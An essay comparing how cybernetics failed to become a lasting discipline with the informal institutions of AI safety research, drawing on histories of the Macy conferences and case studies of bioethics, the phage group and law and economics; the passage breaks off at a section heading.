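# What the fate of cybernetics suggests about AI safety's informal institutions

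## What became of cybernetics, and what does AI safety rest on?

Cybernetics is the study of feedback, control and communication in animals, machines and societies. It took shape in the United States during and just after the Second World War, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues named it in 1947. For some years it attracted several of the most famous scientists in the country. But Umpleby (2008) writes in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* that it "has not thrived as an organized scientific field within American universities". Computing, engineering, biology and family therapy absorbed its ideas, and the name fell out of common use.

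AI safety is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It too developed largely outside university departments, around workshops, online forums, a few philanthropic funders and some well-known founders. Its people and methods could therefore pass into machine learning and policy, much as those of cybernetics passed into computing and engineering, leaving nobody to work on the questions it started with. No full-length comparison of the two fields seems to have been published, so the parallels below are inferences from histories of cybernetics and from evidence about AI safety gathered for other purposes.

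### Feedback and the two papers of 1943

A person lifting a glass of water to her mouth uses her eyes and her sense of where her arm is to keep track of how far the glass still has to go. That distance guides her movement until the glass reaches her mouth, without her deciding which muscles to contract or in what order. Engineers call this negative feedback, in which a system measures the gap between its present state and a goal and uses that gap to correct itself. If the correction is too strong or too late, the hand overshoots, the return swing overshoots further, and the water spills.

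People with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, overshoot when they reach for a glass and spill it, and that fact helped to start cybernetics. During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback. Wiener (1948) writes in *Cybernetics* that he and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness made patients overshoot when reaching for something and go into uncontrollable swings. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was one, and that doctors called it purpose tremor.

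Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) turned this into a general definition in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They called behaviour goal-directed when it is controlled by its own error, the difference between the present state and the final one. By this definition, a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose of its own but a clock does not, because the clock's movement heads for no final state. Engineers had long used feedback in steam engines and thermostats, but, as Pickering stresses, the claim that one analysis would do for machines, animals and people was new.

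The other paper of that year was about the brain. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) treated each firing of a nerve cell as a statement that is either true or false, because a cell either fires or does not. They found that propositional logic, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", can describe the behaviour of any net of such cells, with some additions for nets that contain loops. Conversely, for any logical expression that meets certain conditions, there is a net that behaves as the expression describes. Olshausen and Hillar, in *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, trace both the digital computer and the neural network, the kind of system behind today's AI, to this paper.

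### The Macy conferences and Wiener's book

Rosenblueth had already presented the feedback idea in New York in 1942, at a meeting sponsored by the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity. Some of those present, especially the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, pressed the foundation for a regular series of meetings. It paid for ten conferences between 1946 and 1953, nine in New York and the last in Princeton, and McCulloch chaired them all.

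The conferences were small. *The Macy Conferences*, the American Society for Cybernetics' meeting-by-meeting record, lists 21 core members and one guest for the first, including Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologist Margaret Mead. Von Neumann described the state of digital computers, a colleague described the state of neurophysiology, and Wiener then spoke about self-regulating machines. The first five conferences left no published proceedings. The conferences' title changed repeatedly, and it first included the word "cybernetics" at the seventh, in 1950, after the physicist Heinz von Foerster found the existing title hard to say in English and suggested borrowing Wiener's term. Wiener and von Neumann stopped attending after that conference.

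When McCulloch summed up what the ten conferences had agreed on, the most notable item was that "we have learned to know one another a bit better". *The Macy Conferences* (Whitaker 2003), an essay for the same society, says more sharply that people left as the mathematicians and psychologists they had been when they arrived. This judgement is easier to believe because the society exists to promote cybernetics and had good reason to flatter the conferences.

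Wiener's 1948 book brought cybernetics to a wide public. He and his colleagues took the name from the Greek word for a steersman, partly because ships' steering engines were among the earliest feedback devices. The book treated control and communication together because both depend on messages, whether carried by wires, levers or nerves. It also described an institution that Wiener and Rosenblueth had dreamed of for years, where independent scientists would work together on neglected areas between established fields, each a specialist in one field and well trained in the neighbouring ones. The Macy conferences offered something like this for two or three days at a time.

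In the preface to the second edition, dated 1961, Wiener worried instead that the book would look trite, because ideas that had seemed strange in 1948 had become ordinary tools for communication engineers and designers of automatic controls. This was a large success, and also an early sign that the ideas would continue within those engineering fields.

### Where the founders' work went

Umpleby earned his doctorate at the University of Illinois, where he trained in von Foerster's laboratory, and later became president of the American Society for Cybernetics. He divides the founders' legacy into roughly four research traditions.

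| Founders | What their work became | Main societies |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing and John von Neumann | Computer science, AI and robotics | Association for Computing Machinery; American Association for Artificial Intelligence |
| Norbert Wiener | Control engineering, from thermostats to automated assembly lines | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers |
| Warren McCulloch | Second-order cybernetics | American Society for Cybernetics |
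| Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead | Work in anthropology, psychology and family therapy | American Society for Cybernetics; a group within the International Sociological Association |

Second-order cybernetics studies the observer as part of the system observed. On this view, a family therapist is one of the people interacting in the room and cannot describe the family as if from outside. Von Foerster introduced the term in 1974. The Biological Computer Laboratory, which he founded at Illinois in 1958, was the main American centre for cybernetics in the 1960s.

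The scheme is a little too neat. McCulloch's 1943 paper was an early step towards neural networks, so his work contributed to AI at least as much as to second-order cybernetics, and Umpleby himself names other offshoots, such as biofeedback in medicine. But the scheme does show how unequal the successor fields' institutions were. Computing and control engineering had departments, employers and large professional bodies, while the American Society for Cybernetics, the main organization for work still called cybernetics, usually had fewer than 400 members. According to Umpleby, AI researchers and cyberneticians had little to do with each other after a 1956 conference at Dartmouth, where those who wanted to understand the brain split from those who wanted to build useful programs.

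Mead had hoped cybernetics would give scientists from many disciplines a common language for solving human problems together. "Instead, the whole thing fragmented," she told the cybernetics society's first conference in the late 1960s. Umpleby's short explanation is that the founders of cybernetics never agreed on fundamentals and that the few university programmes closed when the people who had started them retired.

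### What AI safety is and how it grew

Cybernetics suffered from having too many definitions, and AI safety has the same problem to a lesser degree. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish a broad conception of the field from a narrow one. Under the broad Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation, as well as work on bioterrorism or on AI agents that pursue goals of their own. The narrower Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophes that future systems might cause.

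Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broad conception. They think it explains why philosophical work on whether agents have reason to seek power belongs to the same field as technical work on detecting abnormal inputs, since both aim to reduce harm. They also think the narrow conception does damage, because it leads funders and policymakers to overlook research that would make people safer. They do not claim that the field already follows the broad conception, and much of their paper documents how often its researchers and organisations talk and act as if the narrow one were true.

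The comparison with cybernetics mainly concerns the community behind that narrower conception, whichever conception is better, because that community built the forums, fellowships and grant-making. The choice of definition still affects the verdict. If a researcher leaves an AI safety group for an ordinary machine learning department and works on making image classifiers more reliable, she is still doing AI safety under the broad conception but may well have left the field under the narrow one.

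The oldest organisation in this community is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's own timeline, its original goal was to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. Within about three years Yudkowsky had realised that making such a system share human values was a separate problem, now called alignment, and the institute turned to that. Its blog posts led to the forum LessWrong, and it ran a series of research workshops between 2013 and 2018. A few academics also took up the subject. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a critical account of the field in Transformer, mentions the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the thought experiment of an AI bent on making paperclips in 2003, and the computer scientist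 Stuart Russell, who founded a centre at Berkeley in 2016. One professor told Transformer that most other academics regarded the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently.

From the early 2010s DeepMind, and later OpenAI, gave alignment researchers time, prestige and computing power that universities could not offer. Companies and non-profits now do a growing share of alignment work. Many of the non-profits depend on Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is also the main funder of the publication Transformer. Public bodies became involved later. Paul Christiano has worked in all three kinds of organisation, first at OpenAI, then at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, which he founded, and then as head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

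### Informal base, dispersal and the marks of an established field

A field has an informal base when it relies on workshops, forums, personal networks, a few funders and its founders, before it has permanent institutions. Cybernetics and AI safety both began this way, and much may develop from such a start.

The outcome to worry about is dispersal, in which a field's people and methods pass into other fields until no one is responsible for its original questions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the same word for something close to a strength, the spread of AI safety people through industry, academia and policy organisations, which secures them a continuing say in debates about AI. Both can happen at once, as they did in cybernetics. The founders' ideas had enormous influence on engineering and computing, but a question could still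 be left with no one responsible for it.

Wiener's warning about machines may be an example. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which he wrote that the catastrophe of machines dominating people came nearer as machines grew more capable. None of Umpleby's four traditions is mainly about this danger. If MIRI is right that it was the first organisation to work on aligning superhuman AI as a technical problem, no institution did so for at least forty years after Wiener's essay, although computer science, AI and control engineering were flourishing.

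How would one tell that a field is safe from this? Five marks of an established field serve as the test.

- Paid long-term posts let people spend a career on the field's questions without depending on the next grant.
- A supply of students replaces the people who retire, die or move to other work.
- Agreed problems and teaching material allow a newcomer to learn what the field has settled and what remains open.
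- Its own ways of judging work mean that people who know the subject decide what is good, by standards that others can inspect.
- Several independent sources of money ensure that no single funder's change of mind can close most of the field.

No single source supplies this list. It draws on what Umpleby found missing in cybernetics, and on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's remark that a discipline's boundaries matter more once journals, conferences, funding bodies and departments embody them. They regard AI safety as clearly a discipline already, but they require only a recognisably cohesive community of researchers engaged in a common inquiry, and the Macy regulars came close to that for several years. The marks on the list can also take different forms from those of a university department around 1950. Machine learning researchers have largely given up journals for preprints, and nobody concludes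 from this that their field is about to disappear.

The amount of activity in a field is a poor guide to whether it will last. By the seventh Macy conference, *Time* and other magazines had taken an interest in cybernetics, and the physiologist Ralph Gerard was already complaining of inflated claims and excessive publicity. The conferences ended three years later. AI safety is busier and far better funded than cybernetics was then, but that doesn't show whether it has the five marks yet.

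## Why did cybernetics not become a lasting discipline?

Former members and historians have offered at least six explanations for what happened to cybernetics. The explanations differ on when its problems began. This helps in evaluating them, because a cause must come before its effect and several of the proposed causes came rather late.

Scholars disagree about when cybernetics declined. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, a doctoral thesis on the collapse of cybernetics, considers the original movement dead by 1954, a year after the last Macy conference. The historian Ronald Kline's book *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), as summarised in the review *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, describes a "cybernetics craze" that ran through the 1950s and a decline in the 1960s. Schramm (2005), in *Genese und „Verschwinden“ der Kybernetik*,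 a German survey of the literature on the field's origin and "disappearance", writes that until the 1970s cybernetics still seemed on its way to becoming a leading science of the information age. Malapi-Nelson describes the founders' circle and Kline the wider fashion it set off, so both can be right.

Mead's remark that "the whole thing fragmented" was published in 1968, but the American Society for Cybernetics' *A quote from Margaret Mead’s 1967 ‘Cybernetics of Cybernetics’* dates the speech to 1967. She was describing something that had already happened, so whatever broke up cybernetics was at work before 1967, and later events can only have completed the breakup.

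| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1946–1953 | Macy conferences |
| 1948 | Wiener publishes *Cybernetics*; Claude Shannon publishes the founding paper of information theory |
| 1956 | Dartmouth conference on AI |
| 1958 | Von Foerster founds the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) |
| 1964 | The American Society for Cybernetics begins |
| 1967 | Mead tells the society that cybernetics has fragmented |
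| 1974 | Von Foerster introduces the term "second-order cybernetics" |
| 1975 | The BCL closes |
| 1987 | The society turns almost wholly to second-order cybernetics |

### Members stayed in their home disciplines

Umpleby doubts that cybernetics was ever a united movement. "Perhaps it never came together," he writes, because people stayed in their home disciplines. Many of the Macy regulars already had careers in other fields. Stephan writes in a review of Kline's book, *The Cybernetics Moment, Or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, that by the 1980s most early participants had either died or returned to their traditional disciplines.

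Later researchers were in much the same position. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Cybernetics and Systems Science in Academics* (1992), Joslyn and Heylighen observe that people in the field had mostly trained in a traditional specialty, such as biology or management. They learned cybernetics piecemeal, from the two or three subjects they happened to apply it to.

The BCL trained students, but not as cyberneticians. Asaro's *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s* names five graduate students from the laboratory's first years. Three were in electrical engineering, one was taking a master's degree in psychology, and one was studying mathematics and philosophy. One of the engineers, Murray Babcock, built a network of analogue circuits for his doctorate. Its connections grew stronger with use, so the machine developed its own preferred pathways. It measured nothing and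 performed no useful task. As Asaro points out, it made sense only to people who already cared about the theory of self-organising systems. A department considering hiring Babcock would presumably still have judged him as an electrical engineer.

This may have been a symptom of the failure rather than a cause, since members could hardly have left their old jobs if cybernetics had none to offer. Umpleby partly blames universities, where established disciplines often see a field that cuts across them as a threat. But universities made room for other new subjects in these years. The Illinois department that housed the BCL also ran the Digital Computer Laboratory, which built the early high-speed computer ILLIAC, and computing later got its own departments.

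A few universities ran programmes in cybernetics, so the field's reliance on conferences and friendships cannot fully explain its failure. Those programmes lacked people to take over from the founders. At first, researchers who stayed in their own disciplines may just have been responding sensibly to the lack of posts in cybernetics. A generation later, their choice had become a cause of the field's failure, because it had left so few people in a position to train successors.

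### The members never agreed on fundamentals

Umpleby draws on Eric Dent's 1996 doctoral dissertation to explain why cyberneticians never agreed on fundamentals. Dent studied cybernetics alongside related fields such as general systems theory, which looks for principles common to all systems. He argued that after the war these fields had expanded science along eight dimensions: causality, determinism, relationships, holism, environment, self-organization, reflexivity and observation. On his account, each dimension adds an assumption that classical science does not make, and every systems science makes at least one of these new assumptions.

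The problem was that each field chose a different combination. An engineer designing an automatic pilot needs circular causality, since the rudder changes the heading and the heading changes the rudder, but she can leave out the observer. For a family therapist, the observer is a large part of the problem. The two would disagree even about which questions matter. According to Dent, each subfield ended up with its own language, theories and methods.

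Dent's scheme explains why several systems sciences never merged, but Kline's history is more direct evidence about why cybernetics itself did not hold together. Kline describes cybernetics as a site of continual "boundary work", the sociologists' term for arguing over what belongs in a field. According to the summary of these disputes in *Reviews of Recent Publications* (2019), practitioners distinguished cybernetics from information theory, general systems theory and bionics, and then split it into specialities such as management cybernetics and medical cybernetics. Even the founders changed subject, turning after about 1949 from feedback to how to measure information.

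The arguments could be very basic. At one Macy conference, a debate about whether the brain is digital became a debate about what "digital" meant. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Cybernetics Moment by Ronald R. Kline* recounts that the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider ended it by declaring, "We will use the words as best we can."

Still, many fields survive disagreements about fundamentals. Asaro mentions the rivalry in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s between AI researchers who wrote programs for digital computers and those who favoured neural networks. They disagreed about what intelligence is, but the field kept its laboratories and students throughout.

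Schramm finds that cybernetics did have a programmatic core, a kind of shared paradigm, but still failed to secure professorships and departments. He argues that the standard models of how disciplines develop do not cover such a case and that science policy needs a new one. If he is right about the core, Umpleby's "never agreement" is too strong. The two views are compatible if cyberneticians shared some concepts, chiefly feedback and circular causation, but did not agree on which problems to work on next.

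### The claims were too broad

Wiener's book had sold more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949. Stephan, drawing on Kline's evidence, reports that grant proposals mentioning cybernetics were strongly favoured in the 1950s. By 1964, however, many attempts to apply cybernetics had fallen short of their promise, especially in biology and sociology. Engineers and computer scientists kept using feedback and information theory but mostly dropped the name "cybernetics".

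Wiener had foreseen some of this. In *Cybernetics*, he accused friends of "excessive optimism" for hoping to extend the methods of natural science to anthropology, sociology and economics, but they went ahead anyway. The British Society for Literature and Science's *The Cybernetics Moment*, another review of Kline, describes how success in the social sciences diluted and distorted the ideas of cybernetics, which made many of the first generation's mathematicians and physical scientists suspicious.

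Joslyn and Heylighen think cybernetics is less popular than it deserves to be, and they blame its ambition. They write that cyberneticians "stubbornly stick" to theories meant to hold in every domain, while researchers in younger fields such as AI concentrate on specific applications. A theory that abstract is hard to test on a concrete problem, so its weaknesses are hard to find.

Information theory makes a good comparison because it began at almost the same time and also grew partly out of wartime work. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published a theory of how much information a message carries. He measured information by the uncertainty a message removes, and deliberately left out meaning. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, whether heads means a team will kick off or a prisoner will go free. David Auerbach, in *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*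 in Issues in Science and Technology, gives this narrowness as the chief reason information theory has outlasted cybernetics, whose legacy rests on no particular set of equations.

The comparison suggests that breadth hurt cybernetics, but the two cases also differed in whether they had customers. Shannon worked for a telephone company's laboratory, which could immediately use a theory of efficient transmission. Control engineering, the narrow part of Wiener's own work, also had industrial customers and did well. Because the broad work was the part that lacked customers, the comparison cannot show whether breadth or the lack of customers did more harm. In either case, the general science of control and communication made cybernetics distinctive, but no employer particularly needed it.

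Fame also carried cybernetics into science fiction and L. Ron Hubbard's Scientology by 1960, and into the psychedelic culture of the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of the 1960s. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, Kline suggests that science fiction and the counterculture tainted cybernetics in the eyes of some scholars. This probably made a recovery harder, but it came too late to explain why the members of the Macy group had gone their separate ways.

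### AI took the people and the money

A popular explanation, perhaps the best known, is that AI deprived cybernetics of funding. It usually starts with the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where Umpleby says the two groups split.

John McCarthy, who helped to organise Dartmouth, recalls in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence* that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with "cybernetics". He thought cybernetics was wrong to concentrate on analogue feedback, and he wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener "as a guru" or to argue with him.

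AI grew rich on new money, not by taking over a budget that had belonged to cybernetics. The Dartmouth workshop ran on $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation. The large sums came in the 1960s from ARPA, the American defence department's research agency, after Licklider agreed to head an office for computing research there. McCarthy stresses that ARPA began with new money and hardly consulted the scientific establishment. Cyberneticians might well have wished for a larger share of that money.

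The separation was also slower than Umpleby's date suggests. According to Asaro, the AI founders McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell attended the first conference on self-organising systems in 1959, along with the cyberneticians McCulloch, von Foerster and Gordon Pask. They presented their work as parts of a common movement. AI had firmly set itself apart only by the end of the 1960s, partly through struggles over funding.

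Malapi-Nelson argues that the dates don't fit the funding story. That story often relies on a 1969 book by Minsky and Seymour Papert on the limits of simple neural networks, which many people took as the end of research on them. But by 1969, he says, cybernetics was already largely dead, and neural networks had been only one part of it. His chronology is a little too tidy. He treats the BCL as a different enterprise under an old name and says it shut down in 1970, whereas *“Nerve center” of the cybernetic world*, a history of the laboratory, reports that it operated until 1975. His objection doesn't depend on his dates, though, because Mead spoke two years before the 1969 book came out.

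AI's main gain from cybernetics was people, including Minsky and Papert, who were disciples of McCulloch. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Kline believes cybernetics faded because its leading figures died and a less sympathetic younger generation took their place, while AI replaced it within computer science. This fits the 1960s well, but it cannot explain why the founders had done so little to provide for successors in the 1950s, when cybernetics was famous and AI barely existed.

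### The founders fell out

If Malapi-Nelson is right that the movement was dead by 1954, the cause must have come before then. One candidate is a quarrel in 1951, when Wiener broke off all contact with McCulloch, Pitts and their younger colleagues. Malapi-Nelson, following a biography of Wiener, traces the break to a false story that Wiener's wife told him about the younger men and the Wieners' daughter. Oliver Selfridge, one of the youngest members of the group, thought the break did cybernetics enormous damage, because the man who had invented the idea no longer talked to the people developing it.

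The quarrel is a weak explanation for why cybernetics didn't last. Wiener attended his last Macy conference in 1950, the year before the quarrel, so he had probably begun to withdraw already. A field with its own posts and students would also have had a fair chance of surviving the end of even an important friendship.

Malapi-Nelson attributes the collapse of cybernetics to its theory. In 1946 von Neumann wrote to Wiener that McCulloch and Pitts's networks did not adequately explain the human mind, and he proposed studying something simpler, the way a virus reproduces. Malapi-Nelson argues that von Neumann's later work on self-reproducing machines, together with the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby's attempt to treat learning as mechanical, weakened the concept of a machine that cybernetics depended on. This may explain why von Neumann lost interest. But it has an obvious problem as an explanation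 of the collapse, because neural networks went on to become the basis of modern AI, which suggests the ideas were still productive.

### The society came late and turned inward

Nobody founded an American society for cybernetics until 1964, eleven years after the last Macy conference, and the founders acted mainly out of worry about the Soviet Union. Some Soviet thinkers expected cybernetics to supply the theory for running a planned economy, and their government funded it generously. After the "missile gap" of the 1960 presidential campaign, people in Washington began to talk of a "cybernetics gap". Umpleby describes the founders as a Washington luncheon club with members from the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission, IBM and the computer maker Univac. Two reviewers of Kline's book, in Issues in Science and Technology and the Los Angeles Review of Books, say the CIA itself set up the society.

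Cybernetics had no national society in the 1950s, its best years for fame and grants. A society was eventually formed and started a journal with help from a National Science Foundation grant, but in the early 1970s it lost a dispute with the publisher, and the journal continued without it. The journal printed mainly engineering papers, while the field was moving towards biology and the social sciences. The society held no meetings in the late 1970s, and for a few years a rival association operated from Philadelphia before the two reunited.

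In 1987 the society held a conference in the Swiss city of St. Gallen, where its members chose to work almost entirely on second-order cybernetics. Anyone who saw cybernetics as a branch of engineering then had little reason to stay, and membership, usually a little under 400 at best, fell to about 100.

The inward turn came far too late, though, to explain why cybernetics failed. Even the term "second-order cybernetics" dates from seven years after Mead's speech. The Mansfield Amendment, which cut off the BCL's military research money in the early 1970s, also came too late. The society was small before it turned inward, and a small group of like-minded people can adopt a narrow programme more easily than a large and mixed one. Mead had advised the new society to ask itself when it was likely to need "either death or transformation" (reprinted in American Society for Cybernetics, 2010). Twenty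 years later the members chose transformation, and the society lost a good part of its membership as a result.

### Perhaps cybernetics succeeded

Some people deny that cybernetics failed. Whitaker (2003), in *Proliferation of Cybernetics in the 1950's and Beyond*, part of the society's own history of the field, asks whether cybernetics was "Cursed by Success". On this view, its mathematics became the theory of dynamical systems, its work on communication became informatics, its prosthetics grew into robotics, and people forgot that these fields came from cybernetics. The University of Illinois takes a similar view. Distributed Museum's *Heinz von Foerster*, about a former professor there, acknowledges that the field has not survived but credits it with helping to create several others, including cognitive science.

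In *The human face of cybernetics*, Krieg (2005) takes the opposite view, that cybernetics "failed both as a concept and a project". He points out that adaptive computers still did not exist. That argument is much weaker now, because today's leading AI systems are neural networks that improve by correcting their own errors, which is close to what the cyberneticians had in mind. As early as 2017, Auerbach judged that Wiener's way of modelling minds had beaten the symbolic approach of McCarthy and Minsky.

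The ideas of cybernetics did succeed, then, but their absorption into other fields does not explain why cybernetics itself did not last as a discipline. Nearly every science uses statistical methods, yet statistics still has its own departments, professors and students.

Absorption also had drawbacks. Umpleby observes that without university programmes to teach the key ideas, people tend to reinvent them. His example is the work on complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, whose writers rarely refer to cybernetics. Glanville, later president of the society, complained in *A (Cybernetic) Musing*, written around the turn of the millennium, that cybernetics had "fragmented and, apparently, disappeared". He missed the field itself, and the success of its offshoots did not replace it.

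### Which explanations hold up best

The order below is an inference from the dates and comparisons, and no single historian has established it.

1. **Too few successors.** Members kept their careers in other disciplines and trained few people as cyberneticians. This is the only explanation that fits the whole period, from the first Macy conference to the closing of the last programmes, and it accounts for the loss even of programmes that universities had agreed to house. Much of the testimony comes from insiders such as Umpleby, but Kline's archival history points the same way.
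2. **Claims that were too broad.** The survival of information theory and control engineering supports this, with the reservation that both also had paying customers.
3. **No agreement on fundamentals.** The disputes were real and early. They may largely have followed from the breadth of the claims, however, and AI lived through comparable ones.
4. **Competition from AI.** This helps to explain why cybernetics did not recover in the 1960s, when an ambitious student had somewhere better to go. It has little bearing on the 1950s.
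5. **The turn to second-order cybernetics.** It shrank a society that had already failed to establish the field.

The quarrel of 1951 was also one of the least important causes. It may have ended the founders' collaboration sooner, but Wiener and McCulloch would have had to retire eventually, and there was hardly anyone to replace them.

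## Is an informal start itself the problem?

Cybernetics began with small meetings, one foundation that paid for them and several strong personalities, and it trained few successors. Its informal start alone doesn't explain this, because plenty of other fields began with a few patrons and a circle of acquaintances, and some of them now have institutes, journals and compulsory courses. AI safety also started informally, but that alone doesn't mean it will train few successors too.

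Luke Muehlhauser looked at several such fields in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), a study for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to learn how philanthropists had helped young fields grow. He chose his cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016, which makes the study relevant here. However, it comes from a funder with an interest in what funders can achieve, and it does not cover cybernetics.

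### Bioethics and the authority doctors gave up

For decades, Americans regarded doctors as the authorities on medical ethics. In the 1960s heart transplants and other new treatments raised hard ethical questions. So did scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Most of the medical profession saw these questions as a distraction from practising medicine. A mixed group of scholars, many of them theologians or philosophers, began to work on the questions full-time and to call themselves bioethicists.

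Foundations paid for much of what followed. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the initial money for the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, which hired researchers, ran workshops and started what soon became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation funded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. By Muehlhauser's rough estimate, the early funders spent $10–20 million between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without them, though he admits this is hard to know.

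The money probably had as much effect as it did because American doctors had left medical ethics to others. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association let each doctor interpret its ethical principles according to his own conscience. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argues that this created a vacuum of moral authority. When government commissions and courts needed expert advice in the 1970s and 1980s, organised medicine had little to offer, and the bioethicists had been working on the subject for years.

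Baker points out that European doctors never handed medical ethics over to bioethicists. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated with the legal authorities over euthanasia without involving bioethicists in any major decision. Britain's National Health Service quietly restricted kidney dialysis to younger patients, also without consulting them. European medicine faced the same new technologies and dilemmas as American medicine, but European bioethicists remained second-rank authorities. The contrast between Europe and America is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in any of these histories, although their courts and foundations also differed.

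Teaching changed just as fast. None of the 94 American medical schools that replied to a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, and fifteen taught no medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required a course in the first two years. Publishers had produced no textbooks because there had been no market for them, so teachers who suddenly needed one turned to *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had written at the Kennedy Institute. Generations of medical students learned to discuss cases using its four principles: autonomy (respect for the patient's choices), justice, nonmaleficence (doing no harm) and beneficence (doing good).

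A textbook lets people who never met a field's founders teach the field. Wiener's bestseller could hardly do that for cybernetics, because it was more a manifesto than a course.

Hospitals then added to the demand for bioethics. In a 1983 survey of larger hospitals, only 4.3% had an ethics committee. A presidential commission encouraged hospitals to set them up and published a model law for doing so, and by 1985 the figure was 60%. Committee members were told to think about ethics but had little guidance on how, so they too adopted the bioethicists' principles.

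Cybernetics seems never to have had an opening like this. Engineers still worked on controlling machines and psychiatrists still treated families, so a cybernetician with ideas about either had to persuade people who already had authority there. No profession required people to learn cybernetics to qualify.

### Turning a subject into a job

The theologians and philosophers who became bioethicists changed what they did for a living. The sociologists Ben-David and Collins (1966) had already argued, in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, that a new scientific field forms only once there is a new professional role for the people in it.

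Ben-David and Collins's example was experimental psychology in nineteenth-century Germany, which Kusch (1995) discusses in detail in *Psychologism*. Physiology had more prestige than philosophy, but they thought an ambitious scholar had better chances of promotion in philosophy. Physiologists such as Wilhelm Wundt therefore took laboratory methods into philosophy departments and created a hybrid role, the philosopher who ran experiments. Later historians have doubted that it was so easy to advance in philosophy. Kusch accepts the correction but keeps the idea of the hybrid role, because both supporters and opponents of the new psychology argued about it in those terms.

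Wundt founded his laboratory in Leipzig in 1879 and supervised 186 dissertations there. By 1913 experimental psychologists held ten of the 44 full professorships of philosophy at German universities, and seven of them were Wundt's students or his students' students. Many other philosophers wanted the psychologists out. So a field can survive for a generation without its own departments, even among hostile colleagues, if its members hold chairs somewhere and use them to train new members. Many of the Macy regulars also held good university posts, but they mostly used them to train engineers, physiologists and anthropologists.

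The phage group, a circle of biologists in the 1940s and 1950s, began much as the Macy group did. Edgar and Wood recount in *Genetics and Development at the Threshold of Life* how Max Delbrück, a former physicist at Caltech, recognised phages, which are viruses that attack bacteria, as ideal material for finding out what a gene is. Delbrück led the group with two other biologists, Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey. Friendship and shared enthusiasm largely held it together.

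The group also ran a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, to train newcomers as phage researchers or at least teach them enough to follow the work. According to the website Blue Skies Bench Space, virtually every line of teachers and students in American molecular biology goes back to one of the three leaders. That may be a slight exaggeration, but Edgar and Wood also report that many of the leading molecular biologists had been graduate students or postdoctoral fellows in Delbrück's group.

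The phage course and the Macy conferences were both short, sociable gatherings around a few famous scientists. But the Macy conferences brought together people with established careers to exchange ideas. The course taught beginners to do a particular kind of experiment, so they could go home and start work on phages the next week.

The sociologist Nicholas Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, based a general model on the phage group. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, sets out its four stages:

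1. A few scientists come to see a problem in the same new way, perhaps without knowing one another.
2. A network forms, in which pairs and threes of them discuss their work regularly.
3. A cluster forms at one or a few institutions, normally with at least three researchers who have doctorates, and their students.
4. The cluster becomes a specialty when it has a regular way of training people and recruiting them into jobs that institutions recognise as belonging to it.

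A cluster is still fragile because it relies on personal contacts, and most groups never affect the course of science. By these definitions, the Macy group was a network and the BCL was probably a cluster. Cybernetics failed to reach the fourth stage because hardly any institutions had jobs for cyberneticians.

In Mullins's model, a successful cluster also breaks up, because its students do well and take posts elsewhere. From outside, this can look just like dispersal. But in their new laboratories, the phage group's students kept working on the group's questions about genes.

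Strong personalities can help at this stage. Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions, owed much of its early growth to Henry Manne. Muehlhauser, drawing on a history by Steven Teles, recounts that Manne raised money for economics seminars for law professors and judges, the first law-school centre in the subject, and fellowships that put economics students through law school. Sixteen of the 33 fellows got academic posts, and by 1990 some 40% of federal judges had attended one of his seminars. The John M. Olin Foundation then paid for programmes at Chicago, Yale and Harvard, and at eight more universities between 1986 and 1989. The field relied heavily on Manne and its leading patron, the Olin Foundation, but they left it with teachers in most of the top American law schools.

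### AI survived without agreement

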